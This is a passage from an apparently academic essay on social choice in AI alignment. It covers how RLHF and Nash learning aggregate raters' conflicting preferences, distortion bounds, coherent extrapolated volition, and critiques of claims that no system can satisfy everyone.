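Sixty percent of the raters like both detail and humour, and value a unit of detail twice as much as a unit of humour. The other 40% dislike both, and dislike humour twice as much as detail. The edited response has slightly less humour and slightly more detail than the plain one, so both groups prefer it.

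But when we fit the two weights to all the comparisons, we get about 0.22 for humour and 0.05 for detail, and the edited response scores lower than the plain one. The same 60% majority prefers the funny response and the detailed response to the plain one. The funny response has only one extra unit of humour, so the humour weight must be large to explain that majority. The detailed response has ten extra units of detail, so a small weight per unit is enough. The differences in the comparison that everyone agrees on are so small that it has little effect on the fit.

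More raters would not help, because the example already uses exact population shares. The model can also represent the shared preference, since either group's own weights would rank the edited response higher.

Halpern and colleagues report that Luise Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that Bradley-Terry training and many similar methods can contradict raters' unanimous preferences when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These proofs show only that such cases exist, and real raters are seldom unanimous. The failure still matters because respecting unanimous preferences is a basic requirement that every standard voting rule meets. Knowing that ideal training would follow the Borda count doesn't tell us that a particular reward model meets it.

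### Comparisons don't show who gains most

If the three groups always pick the policy they rank higher, changing Group 1's utilities from 10, 0 and 2 to 1, 0 and 0.2 would not change any of their comparisons. But A's average utility over the population would fall from 4.50 to 0.45, and A would go from the best policy to the worst.

How consistently a person chooses gives some information about how strong their preference is. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who strongly prefers one of two responses will nearly always pick it, while someone who hardly cares will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. With enough answers from one person, a developer could estimate how strong that person's preferences are, but ordinary training data pools everyone's answers and doesn't identify who gave them.

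Suppose that a quarter of people gain 6 points from X compared with Y and the rest lose 1. The formula predicts that X wins about 45% of comparisons, the same share as if everyone lost about 0.2 points. X is better on average by 0.75 points in the first population and worse in the second, but pooled data about X and Y cannot distinguish the two populations, however much is collected. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

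Measuring the strength of a preference by hesitation also assumes a particular way of putting different people's preferences on a common scale. It treats two people as caring equally if they are equally consistent, much as Ng's method treats the smallest noticeable gain in happiness as equal for everyone. A decisive person therefore counts for more than a hesitant one, even with no more at stake.

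Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the chosen response might be when the developer can't find the best one. They use a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

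They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that someone picks X over Y with probability σ(β × (u(X) − u(Y))). The number β measures how decisive people are. With β = 10, even a difference of 0.3 leads someone to pick the better response 95% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

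For β = 10 this is very close to 5.

The number comes from how much each person's utility moves the vote. Someone who gains a full point from X picks it almost every time, which adds about half a vote compared with a coin toss. Someone who gains only 0.01 picks X with probability 0.525, which adds 0.025 of a vote. The second person therefore adds 2.5 votes per point of utility, five times the first person's 0.5, so pooled comparisons overcount weak preferences relative to strong ones.

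Suppose X has a utility of 1 for 10% of people and 0 for the rest, while Y has a utility of 0.023 for the other 90% and 0 for the first 10%. Y wins slightly more than half the comparisons. But X's average utility is 0.1 and Y's is about 0.021, so choosing Y gives up almost four fifths of the average utility X would provide.

### Choosing a lottery that nothing beats

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that when the developer sets no limit on how far the chatbot may move from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most some multiple of β². When the developer does set a limit, as developers do in practice, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order, and the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently of each other, the distortion has no upper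 bound, even for a fixed β.

Nash learning from human feedback does better. It builds on maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses a lottery (a probability distribution) over responses instead of a single response. One lottery beats another if, averaged over random draws of one response from each, more than half of people prefer the first lottery's response. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it.

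If one response beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it, so in the running example it picks C. In a Condorcet cycle, it chooses at random, with fixed probabilities. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery then picks A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against B, for example, it has A's 20-point lead half the time and C's 40-point deficit a quarter of the time, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin against A and C is also zero.

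We can think of this as a game in which two players each choose a response, and the player whose response more people prefer wins. Nash learning trains a chatbot to play this game against versions of itself, without having to turn the comparisons into a single score for each response. The table compares the worst cases for large β.

| Method | No limit on moving from the original model | Must stay near the original model |
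|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about β and a multiple of β² | at least exponential in β, sometimes unlimited |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |

This is a strong argument for Nash learning if a developer worries about the worst case and has only anonymous comparisons. It is weaker as a prediction about an ordinary chatbot, because the bounds give no information about how often bad cases arise. A guarantee of β/2 also permits large losses. In the running example, Nash learning and RLHF both choose C, even though A's average utility is about one and a half times C's.

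Under maximal lotteries, adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the total probability of that option and its copies. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can still change the lottery, however close it is to the original.

### Two answers from the same person

Much of the missing information would be available if developers recorded which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe one response that is worth 2 to everybody and another that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average value, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. With one comparison per person, each response wins half the time, which would also happen if everyone were indifferent between them.

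Now ask each person twice. If nobody cares, the two answers will match half the time. If half the people gain a point from the second response and half lose a point, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the answers will match about 61% of the time. So matching answers show that people disagree, where before there seemed to be only noise. (This assumes that people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look as if she has a strong preference.)

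In practice the two comparisons can involve different responses. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, if people's utilities depend on known features in a suitably simple way, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer could then combine the types' utilities in whatever way seems fair, including one that protects the worst-off. Asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to answer, can also reveal more than a simple comparison does.

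Shirali and colleagues use paired answers to estimate how much people disagree about each pair of responses, then correct the training for that disagreement. They also consider a dataset in which every type of user labels every pair. With such a dataset, a developer can learn the average utilities correctly by training only on the pairs where all the types agree.

To test this, they took public chatbot conversations and relabelled them as if three types of user had rated them, one preferring long text, one medium and one short. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. With labels that all three types agreed on, it agreed on 93.9%. For chatbots tuned directly without a reward model, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The gains are modest, and preferences about length are much simpler than preferences about politics.

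Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct tuning method guaranteed to reach the right answer must discard every disagreement, which also seems wasteful. A developer can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the models' scores, but this requires training more models.

Another obstacle is that many people think a voting rule should never choose an option that loses to every other by majority vote. Gölz and colleagues show that methods with roughly this property cannot get distortion below about β/2, however many comparisons each person makes. Avoiding such options can also conflict with maximising average utility. In the running example, with the original numbers, a company that learned everyone's utilities perfectly and maximised their average would have to adopt policy A, which would lose a majority vote to either alternative.

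### What four sets of human choices suggest

The worst cases above are invented. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, offers some evidence of how much is lost with real preferences. It treats choosing a model as choosing among the effects the model would have on people.

The study describes each option by a list of features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a system has to choose between pairs of options. For each pair, take the difference between the two options' features and multiply it by how far the system's probability of choosing the first option is above or below one half. The average over all the pairs is the system's impact:

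ψ(θ) = average of α × (σ(α · θ) − ½)

Here α is the difference in features for one pair, and θ is the list of weights the system uses to choose. A person with weights θₙ gets a welfare of θₙ · ψ, relative to a system that always chooses by coin toss. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

This description helps because total welfare is a simple weighted sum of the entries in ψ, but depends in a complicated way on the system's own weights. The possible impacts also form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Finding the best system is then a standard optimisation problem. The problem stays just as simple if a developer adds a limit, such as that no one may end up worse off than under a coin toss.

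Under these assumptions, a model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone as a system that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. This result and the Borda count result both follow because predicted and actual wins match. In the running example, if the assistant chooses with the fitted probabilities, C wins 60% of its comparisons, the same average share as if random raters decided. The developer gets C almost every time only by optimizing the assistant strongly for high scores.

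If raters' choices are partly random, a rater can gain influence by answering as if she were certain. Otherwise, no one can gain by misreporting.

The study estimated preferences from real choices in four domains and calculated how much total welfare falls if the system follows a randomly chosen person instead of maximising the total. The last column gives the average split between the majority and the minority on each choice.

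| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average split |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 83 to 17 |
| Which chatbot response is better | 26.0% | 80 to 20 |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 76 to 24 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | about 70 to 30 |

The loss rises as people disagree more. In theory it could approach 100% if a few people cared intensely about something and a large majority mildly preferred the opposite, but none of the four datasets had that pattern.

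These figures are for following a randomly chosen person, not for trained chatbots. Fitting a model to pooled comparisons gives the same result only if raters are perfectly consistent and the same mix of raters answers every question. The food data come from just 19 people, though each made 45 choices. The chatbot data cover 2,387 people, but each response is reduced to 15 features. Adding squared features to the utilities clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, where it hardly changed the conclusions about welfare. All the totals depend on using consistency as a common scale.

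Maximising total welfare does not protect everyone either. With the chatbot data, some people ended up worse off than under a coin toss, whether the system maximised total welfare, learned from pooled comparisons or followed a randomly chosen person. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removed these harms but lowered the average. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

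### Two meanings of "unrealizable"

Shirali and colleagues call learning from a mixed population "unrealizable" in the statistical sense. Even if the Bradley-Terry formula describes each person perfectly, generally no single set of scores makes it describe the whole population.

In the example with three groups, no scores fit all three comparisons. The formula reproduces C's 65% against B only if C's score is 0.62 above B's, and B's 55% against A only if B's score is 0.20 above A's. C's score is then 0.82 above A's, which implies that 69% of people prefer C to A, but only 55% do.

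Whether the groups' preferences are jointly realizable is a separate question. On the looser standard of satisfaction they are, because of C, even though no single set of scores fits their comparisons.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose there are only two policies, 60% of people want the first and 40% the second, and nobody will accept the policy they didn't want. A score 0.41 higher for the first policy fits the comparisons exactly, but whichever policy the company adopts will be unacceptable to some people.

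## What the joint realizability test says, and who uses it

Joint realizability requires a feasible option that satisfies everyone, but this leaves open how good an option must be to satisfy someone and which options are feasible. Writers who rely on the test answer these questions differently, often without saying so, and whether the three groups in the running example pass depends on the answers.

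### Four versions of the test

The strictest version, the favourite test, requires one feasible option that everybody likes best. The groups fail it because their favourites differ. Almost any large population will fail it too, since one person with a different favourite is enough.

The **threshold test** is a looser version that requires one option to give everybody at least a set minimum utility. With the original numbers and a minimum of 2, the groups pass because C gives them 2, 3 and 5. With a minimum of 3, they fail because A gives two groups 0, and Group 1 gets 0 from B and only 2 from C.

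The minimum is a constraint, so Group 1's large gain from A can't make up for what the others lose. If each group sets its own minimum, the company doesn't need a common scale, which is an advantage over adding utilities. We could rewrite Group 1's utilities as 1, 0 and 0.2 and its minimum as 0.2, and C would still pass. But somebody has to set each minimum, and any group can make a passing policy fail by raising its own. If Group 1 raises its minimum to 2.5, no policy meets every group's minimum.

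**The lottery test.** The company could also count lotteries as feasible and require only that everybody's average utility reach the minimum. An equal chance of each policy gives the groups 4, 3 and 3, so they now pass at 3. The company can do slightly better by choosing A with probability 7/27 (about 26%) and B and C with probability 10/27 each (about 37%):

- Group 1: 7/27 × 10 + 10/27 × 2 = 90/27
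- Group 2: 10/27 × 6 + 10/27 × 3 = 90/27
- Group 3: 10/27 × 4 + 10/27 × 5 = 90/27

Each group gets 10/3, or about 3.33. No lottery can give all three groups more than that, because each policy's utilities add up to 10 across the groups, and so do every lottery's average utilities.

How satisfied people end up depends on how often the company draws a policy. If it draws one policy and keeps it, Groups 2 and 3 have a 26% chance of getting a policy worth nothing to them. If the assistant draws again for each question, everyone who uses it often gets something close to the average, but nobody knows what kind of answer to expect.

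The possible-world test is the most permissive version. It ignores limits on resources and requires only that everybody could be satisfied in some possible world. The groups conflict partly because the company runs one assistant with one policy. With unlimited resources, it could build each group an assistant with that group's favourite policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost if people who disagree each run their own AI system, where those systems have little effect on outsiders.

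This assumes that people care only about their own assistant. If Group 1 wants to hear a machine's political opinions and some members of Group 2 want nobody to hear them, extra assistants won't help, because no possible world satisfies both wishes.

| Test | What has to exist | Result for the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | One policy that everyone likes best | Fail |
| Threshold | One policy that gives everyone the minimum | Pass up to a minimum of 2 |
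| Lottery | A lottery that gives everyone the minimum on average | Pass up to a minimum of 10/3 |
| Possible world | A way to satisfy everyone with unlimited resources | Pass, if people care only about their own assistant |

### Enough apples for everyone

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, rejects the favourite test and adopts something like the threshold test. He worries that talk of aligning AI systems with human values wrongly suggests that everyone will end up agreeing about everything. People with different preferences already live together peacefully, and he thinks AI systems with enough resources might make this easier. For Sarma, a goal structure is compatible with humans if it achieves a "mutually satisfactory set of outcomes" within the limits of the available resources.

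Sarma illustrates the limits with two people who each want at least one apple. They have no disagreement if there are two apples, but if there is only one, conflict may be inevitable unless some other factor settles who gets it. He concludes that nobody can properly analyse value alignment for very powerful AI systems without knowing what physical resources those systems control.

The example shows that people can fail the threshold test without disagreeing about values. The two people want the same thing, neither objects to the other having it, and their preferences are the same whether there is one apple or two. A coin toss would give each a half chance of getting the single apple, but that satisfies them only if a half chance is enough for both.

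Abundance does not remove every conflict. A second copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* would not help Prude and Lewd, because Prude objects to Lewd reading the book at all. Abundance also does not help when people want more than their neighbours have. If each of Sarma's two people wanted more apples than the other, no number of apples would satisfy both.

### Acting only where people would agree

Coherent extrapolated volition tests for agreement on each issue separately, using people's idealised wishes instead of their present ones. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the first task for an extremely powerful AI system.

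Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and taking box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts. The system would model each person's mind in detail and use the model to predict what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further together with other people.

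Correcting a factual mistake is the easy case. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The system finds that Fred really acts out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. He recognises that such predictions become less trustworthy the further they go, and suggests three ways to measure the trouble:

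- **Spread** is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- **Muddle** is how far they contradict themselves, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't have one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as they are now.

After extrapolating everybody's wishes, the system looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many people that strong disagreement doesn't counter. Coherence differs from a majority vote because a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It also doesn't require unanimity, and he suggests that a confident prediction of about 80% agreement might be enough for some early decisions.

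Yudkowsky also wants the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a reason to expect more agreement about what to prevent. People can argue at length over what would count as alignment with all of humanity, but almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if humans could no longer survive. Yudkowsky was unsure how many of these rules to build in at the start, and in the same essay he downgraded the ones about coherence and influence to optional.

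Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the system should leave the options open. In a remark quoted in GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says "coherent" means only that the system should act on the parts of people's wishes that are coherent, not that their wishes will turn out to be so. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should stop and call a programmer or shut itself down. The programmers may try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, but they must not force an answer. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in this sense.

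In a later account on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, almost everyone might agree, after reflection, that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, and still disagree about pizza toppings. On this account, the system should ignore the places where people's wishes conflict if there are only a few, but if conflicts turn up everywhere, the builders probably chose a bad definition of people's wishes.

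Conflicts are harder to ignore when the system has to act. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, the account recommends a kind they both like. If there isn't one, it recommends finding a kind that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and flipping a coin to decide who gets their way. It would also be silly to leave a starving crowd unfed because no topping suits everybody.

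The assistant is in a similar position. All three groups prefer C to D, the policy of carelessly misstating a position, so a system that acted only on agreement could safely rule out D. The groups disagree about A, B and C, but the assistant has to respond somehow when a user asks a political question. The advice about juice suggests choosing C, which every group rates above zero.

Extrapolation might remove the conflict. If Group 2 wants the assistant to refuse only because the group wrongly thinks a chatbot's opinions would swing elections, better information would change its ranking. Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to shrink this way. He also expects hatreds to cancel out, because people hate different enemies, while goodwill such as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's adds up. These are reasons for hope, but they don't prove that the conflict would disappear, because Group 2 might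 dislike opinionated machines however much it learned.

Yudkowsky's test doesn't guarantee joint realizability, because the system can act on a coherent wish that leaves a minority badly dissatisfied. He admits that if 80% of humanity had selfish extrapolated wishes, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He calls this "a real possibility" and considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

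### A claimed proof that no system can satisfy everyone

Some writers say outright that one system cannot satisfy everybody. Kanwal and Tran report that formal models with several stakeholders show that no single objective can satisfy all of them at once. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), citing a paper by Henselmans and co-authors, calls fair alignment with many stakeholders in a single system "impossible as such". The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* argues more cautiously that it will be very hard to align an AI system with humans in general if humans aren't aligned with one another.

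Whether such claims are true depends on what it takes to satisfy someone. If people must get their favourite, the claims hold for nearly any group, but C is a counterexample if 2 points are enough. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) states its definitions and assumptions precisely enough for us to check.

They assume that each group judges every action in every situation to be either morally acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. It achieves universal moral alignment if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. This is the threshold test with yes-or-no judgments, applied to each action the policy might take.

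**Can one policy be acceptable to everyone?** Their first proposition says no, given three assumptions:

1. Each group has an internally consistent set of judgments.
2. In some situation, at least one action is acceptable to one group and unacceptable to another.
3. Every action the policy might take is acceptable to at least one group.

The running example satisfies all three assumptions and has a policy acceptable to everyone. If each group accepts any policy worth at least 2 to it, Group 1 accepts A and C, while Groups 2 and 3 accept B and C. The groups disagree about A, as the second assumption requires, but an assistant that always follows C never does anything unacceptable to anyone.

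The proposition is therefore false as stated. Disagreement about one action doesn't prevent people from agreeing about another. To repair the proof, Habib and colleagues would have to assume that in some situation every available action is unacceptable to some group. They seem to have this in mind when they describe the groups' moral frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint", but their second assumption is much weaker. With the stronger assumption, the proposition is true but follows immediately from the definition.

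Another problem is that the third assumption doesn't exclude systems that avoid offence by refusing to answer, although Habib and colleagues want it to. It excludes only actions that no group accepts, and refusal is Group 2's favourite policy.

How often every available action is unacceptable to someone is an empirical question, and it depends on the number of groups and possible answers. If ten groups each accept a random half of all possible answers, any given answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being acceptable to all ten, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 answers will be. With twenty groups, that chance falls to about 0.3%. Real groups don't judge at random, but a chatbot has far more possible answers than a ballot has candidates, which makes compromises easier to find.

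The second proposition concerns what Habib and colleagues call universal moral misalignment, which happens when a policy has some chance of doing something unacceptable to each group. Even an assistant that offends each group only once in a million conversations meets this definition.

Habib and colleagues now assume "strict intolerance", meaning that there are as many actions as groups and each group accepts only its own action. In the running example, this would hold if each group accepted only its favourite. Habib and colleagues claim that, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, an algorithm that maximises fairness or social welfare will choose every action with equal probability. With three groups, each group would then find the policy's behaviour unacceptable two thirds of the time.

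But that theorem is about people who misreport their rankings to get a better result, and it doesn't imply that any algorithm will choose equal probabilities. Maximising total welfare doesn't imply it either. Each action is acceptable to exactly one group, so if the groups count equally, all actions and all lotteries over them have the same total. If each person counts equally, the best policy is to always choose A, which is acceptable to 45% of people.

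Ordinary training on comparisons would not generally produce equal probabilities. Suppose people always pick their favourite when it appears in a comparison and otherwise choose at random. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 62.5% with C, so it gets the highest score. If a developer pushes hard for high scores, the assistant will nearly always follow A. If the groups were equal in size, all three policies would get the same score, and tuning would not change the original model's probabilities.

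If the company wants to be fair, in the sense of maximising the chance that the worst-off group gets an acceptable action, it should give each action a probability of one third. The proposition therefore describes the result of one idea of fairness. A company could instead avoid universal misalignment by always siding with one group, but the other groups would then have a stronger complaint than under equal probabilities.

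**What if people accept an average?** The third proposition replaces the yes-or-no judgments with scores from 0 to 1. Each group needs an average score of at least τ, which makes this a lottery test. Each group gives its own favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score ε, below τ. If all N actions are equally likely, each group's average is

1/N × 1 + (N − 1)/N × ε = ε + (1 − ε)/N

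The average falls as the number of groups rises, because each group gets its favourite less often. It drops below τ when

N > (1 − ε)/(τ − ε)

Habib and colleagues let τ differ between groups and use the lowest value in the formula, so that once N is large enough, every group falls short. This result is correct if the probabilities are equal. With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the limit on N is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Two groups get an average of 0.6 each and are satisfied, but three groups get about 0.47 each and are not. With a less demanding τ of 0.3, the limit is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so at most eight groups can be satisfied.

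If every group has the same τ, changing the probabilities won't avoid the limit. With τ = 0.5, each group needs its favourite to have a probability of at least 0.375, and three such probabilities add up to more than 1. The company can still satisfy two groups by choosing between their favourites with equal probability, which gives those groups 0.6 each and the third 0.2. An equal lottery over all three favourites is the fair policy, but it does worst by this measure because it satisfies no group.

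The proposition also assumes that no compromise exists, because each group gives the same low score to everything except its favourite. Adding one action that every group scores at 0.6 would satisfy any number of groups when τ = 0.5. Habib and colleagues also claim that one group with such sharp preferences makes universal alignment impossible, but if Group 3 accepted only C, C would still satisfy everybody as long as the other groups accepted it too.

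Habib and colleagues are right that when every possible response is unacceptable to someone, better learning won't produce one acceptable to all. But their propositions don't establish their larger conclusion, that value learning is fundamentally flawed and there may be "no single value function to learn". Even under strict intolerance, a developer can write down a function that scores each action by the share of people who accept it, though people may reject that function as a target.

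Their practical advice doesn't depend on the proofs. They recommend asking people which responses they find acceptable, as well as which they prefer, and testing how systems behave when "no answer is jointly acceptable". Ordinary comparisons can't identify those cases, because they would show that Group 1 prefers A to C and C to B, but not whether Group 1 finds C acceptable.

### From conflicting values to an ill-defined target

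Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the same conflicts among people to argue that alignment isn't well defined. He doesn't require that some option satisfy everyone.

To call a system misaligned, we need a standard to compare it with. Großmann thinks harmful results alone can't provide one, because people can describe almost any harm as unintended once it has happened. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000. It would have done nothing wrong by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later caused serious harm, a standard based on results would make the system misaligned in retrospect.

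So someone has to specify the target in advance, and Großmann argues that human values don't determine a single target. They differ between people and often conflict, and people may not agree on the best outcome even for a single decision. Values are also hard to infer from behaviour, and they change over time, partly because of AI systems.

He finds the same difficulty in a much narrower task, removing bias from the word associations that a program learns from text. One well-known method removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge that the first is a harmful stereotype and the second is part of what "queen" means.

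This is a good argument that preferences alone don't determine the target, but it doesn't show that no target is possible. The three groups fail the favourite test, yet the company can still get a definite ranking of the policies by using total utility, the lowest utility any group gets, or Borda score. The difficulty is that the groups will disagree about which of these targets to use.

Passing a realizability test wouldn't remove that difficulty, because more than one option can pass and the company would still need a reason to choose between them. On the lottery test with a minimum of 3, both the equal lottery and the one with probabilities 7/27, 10/27 and 10/27 satisfy everyone. Group 1 prefers the equal lottery, which gives it 4 instead of 3.33, and the other two groups prefer the alternative.

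Großmann considers two replies. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling suggest aligning AI systems with principles produced by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Other researchers argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives without resolving the conflict. He agrees that developers can build useful systems despite the inconsistency, but adds that somebody must keep making moral choices about how to balance the objectives. He also accepts that for a narrow task a developer can state the target directly, for example by restricting an AI agent to a list of approved actions.

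## Whether a coherent target has to pass the test

The two lotteries at the end of the last section show that a realizability test doesn't single out one target. The test could still be a minimum standard that every coherent target has to meet. Habib and colleagues seem to assume this when they conclude from unavoidable disagreement that there may be no single value function to learn. That step needs an argument connecting coherence with satisfying everyone, which philosophers have made only for the case of a single person.

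### The case for the test

Worsnip writes in *Coherence* that philosophers use the word "coherence" in "a bewildering variety of ways". Fullhart and Martinez (2023) propose one precise definition in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, on which a person's attitudes are coherent if and only if they could all fit the world at once. A belief fits the world if it is true, and an intention fits if the person carries it out.

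The definition applies to a list of some attitudes a person has at a given time and some she lacks. The list is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which every attitude it says she has is satisfied and the list still describes her correctly. For example, she might intend to officiate at a friend's wedding and believe that she won't manage it unless she now intends to get ordained, but lack that intention. In any world where she officiates and her belief is true, she does intend to get ordained, so the list no longer describes her correctly and her attitudes are incoherent.

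The definition also explains what is wrong with preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Fullhart and Martinez treat preferring A to B as believing that A is better than B. Any ranking of the three options, with or without ties, makes at least one of the three beliefs false.

The wishes of the three groups in the running example would fail this test if they were one person's intentions, because an assistant with one policy cannot always give its own opinion, always refuse to answer and always set out the main positions. A target made from those wishes might therefore seem incoherent too.

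A second argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out its general form, which we can apply to the company:

1. The company ought to satisfy Group 1, it ought to satisfy Group 2, and it ought to satisfy Group 3.
2. Anyone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them. Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.
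3. Anyone who ought to do something is able to do it.
4. The company is unable to satisfy all three groups.

The first two premises imply that the company ought to satisfy all three groups. The third premise then implies that it can, which contradicts the fourth. So a target that requires the company to satisfy each group makes sense only if some feasible policy satisfies them all.

The test also has a simpler motivation. Policy A has the highest total utility with the original numbers, but it gives Groups 2 and 3 nothing. Members of those groups could fairly wonder in what sense the target is theirs, since it may look to them like Group 1's alone.

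### From one mind to many

Fullhart and Martinez's definition is persuasive for one person because someone who notices that her intentions conflict has a reason to give one of them up. When two people notice that they both want the last apple, neither has made a mistake, and if one gives way, she does so out of generosity rather than to correct an error. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, defends a similar account, on which attitudes are irrational together if they cannot all succeed, but he adds the condition that this impossibility must be transparent to the person who has them. A population cannot meet that condition because it has no single mind to which its conflicts could be transparent.

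Applying the definition to everybody's pooled preferences also gives odd results. If preferring A to B means believing that A is better overall, then two people who rank even one pair of options differently have beliefs that cannot both be true. The population would fail even if everyone had the same favourite and disagreed only about second place. If it means believing that A is better for oneself, different people's beliefs never conflict, because A can be better for Group 1 while B is better for Group 2. Every population of individually consistent people would then pass, including two people who each want the only apple.

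The tests in the last section avoid this problem by treating preferences as desires, which are satisfied when people get what they want. But the definition is disputed even for one person. Someone at a party may want to stay because she is having fun and want to leave because she has to get up early, and she seems perfectly rational. Fullhart and Martinez reply that she really wants fun and rest, and could have both in some possible world. They accept that she is incoherent if she wants both to stay and to leave for their own sake.

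Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, agrees that desires are inconsistent when it is impossible to fulfil them all, but denies that this is a defect. Such conflicts are common, and she argues that they are no worse for a person than conflicts that arise from circumstances. Marino (2010), in *Moral Rationalism and the Normative Status of Desiderative Coherence*, adds that coherence among desires can be useful, and sometimes morally valuable, but that rationality doesn't require it.

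Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, explain why desires might differ from beliefs in this way. Someone may want to have a child because she wants to raise a family, and also want not to have one because she wants to sleep through the night and worries that the child might be unhappy. Both desires have a basis, since having a child would be good in some ways and bad in others. A statement cannot be true in some ways and false in others, which is why contradictory beliefs are a fault. But "best" is like "true" in this respect, because having a child cannot be both the best choice and not the best choice.

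This distinction applies well to an aggregated target. The groups' preferences may conflict without anyone being confused, as the considerations for and against having a child may, but the target's ranking has to be consistent because it is like the conclusion about what is best.

The argument from "ought implies can" needs a different reply. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, notes that the argument's principles apply to individual agents. In Sophocles' play, Antigone ought to bury her brother and Creon ought to prevent the burial. Nobody can choose both acts, so it makes no sense to say that somebody ought to do both. This reply doesn't help the company, because it is a single agent choosing for everybody.

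The company should reject the first premise instead. The proposal requires a system to count each group's preferences, not to satisfy every group. The company can give the groups weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and add up the results. Counting Group 2 doesn't prevent it from counting Group 1, so it can carry out all of these duties together and no contradiction follows. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can afford a meaningful donation to only one of several deserving charities. She ought to give to one or another of them, and she has not failed morally by leaving out the rest.

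### Ranking options when people conflict

*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) defines a moral theory as coherent if it has no gaps or inconsistencies within its domain. This definition fits a target better than joint satisfiability does. A target with gaps would sometimes give no guidance, and an inconsistent target would sometimes recommend incompatible actions.

A weighted sum has neither fault. Once the company has put the groups' utilities on a common scale and chosen weights, every option gets a number, so any two options can be compared and the ranking can't contain a cycle. If the number of options is finite, at least one has the highest total. With the original utilities and each person counting once, the target ranks the policies A, C, B. There is still a best option when lotteries are added, because a lottery's total is an average of its policies' totals and can't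 exceed the highest of them.

None of this depends on how much the groups agree. If two people want the only apple and care about nothing else, giving it to either produces a total of 1. The target ranks the two options equally, which is still consistent guidance, and a coin toss can decide between them.

A system can also lack a best option when nobody's preferences conflict. Suppose that for every whole number n there is an option that everyone values at n/(n + 1). Everyone ranks the options the same way, but no option is best, because the next one is always slightly better. A test of whether people agree wouldn't detect this problem, because it comes from the endless list of options.

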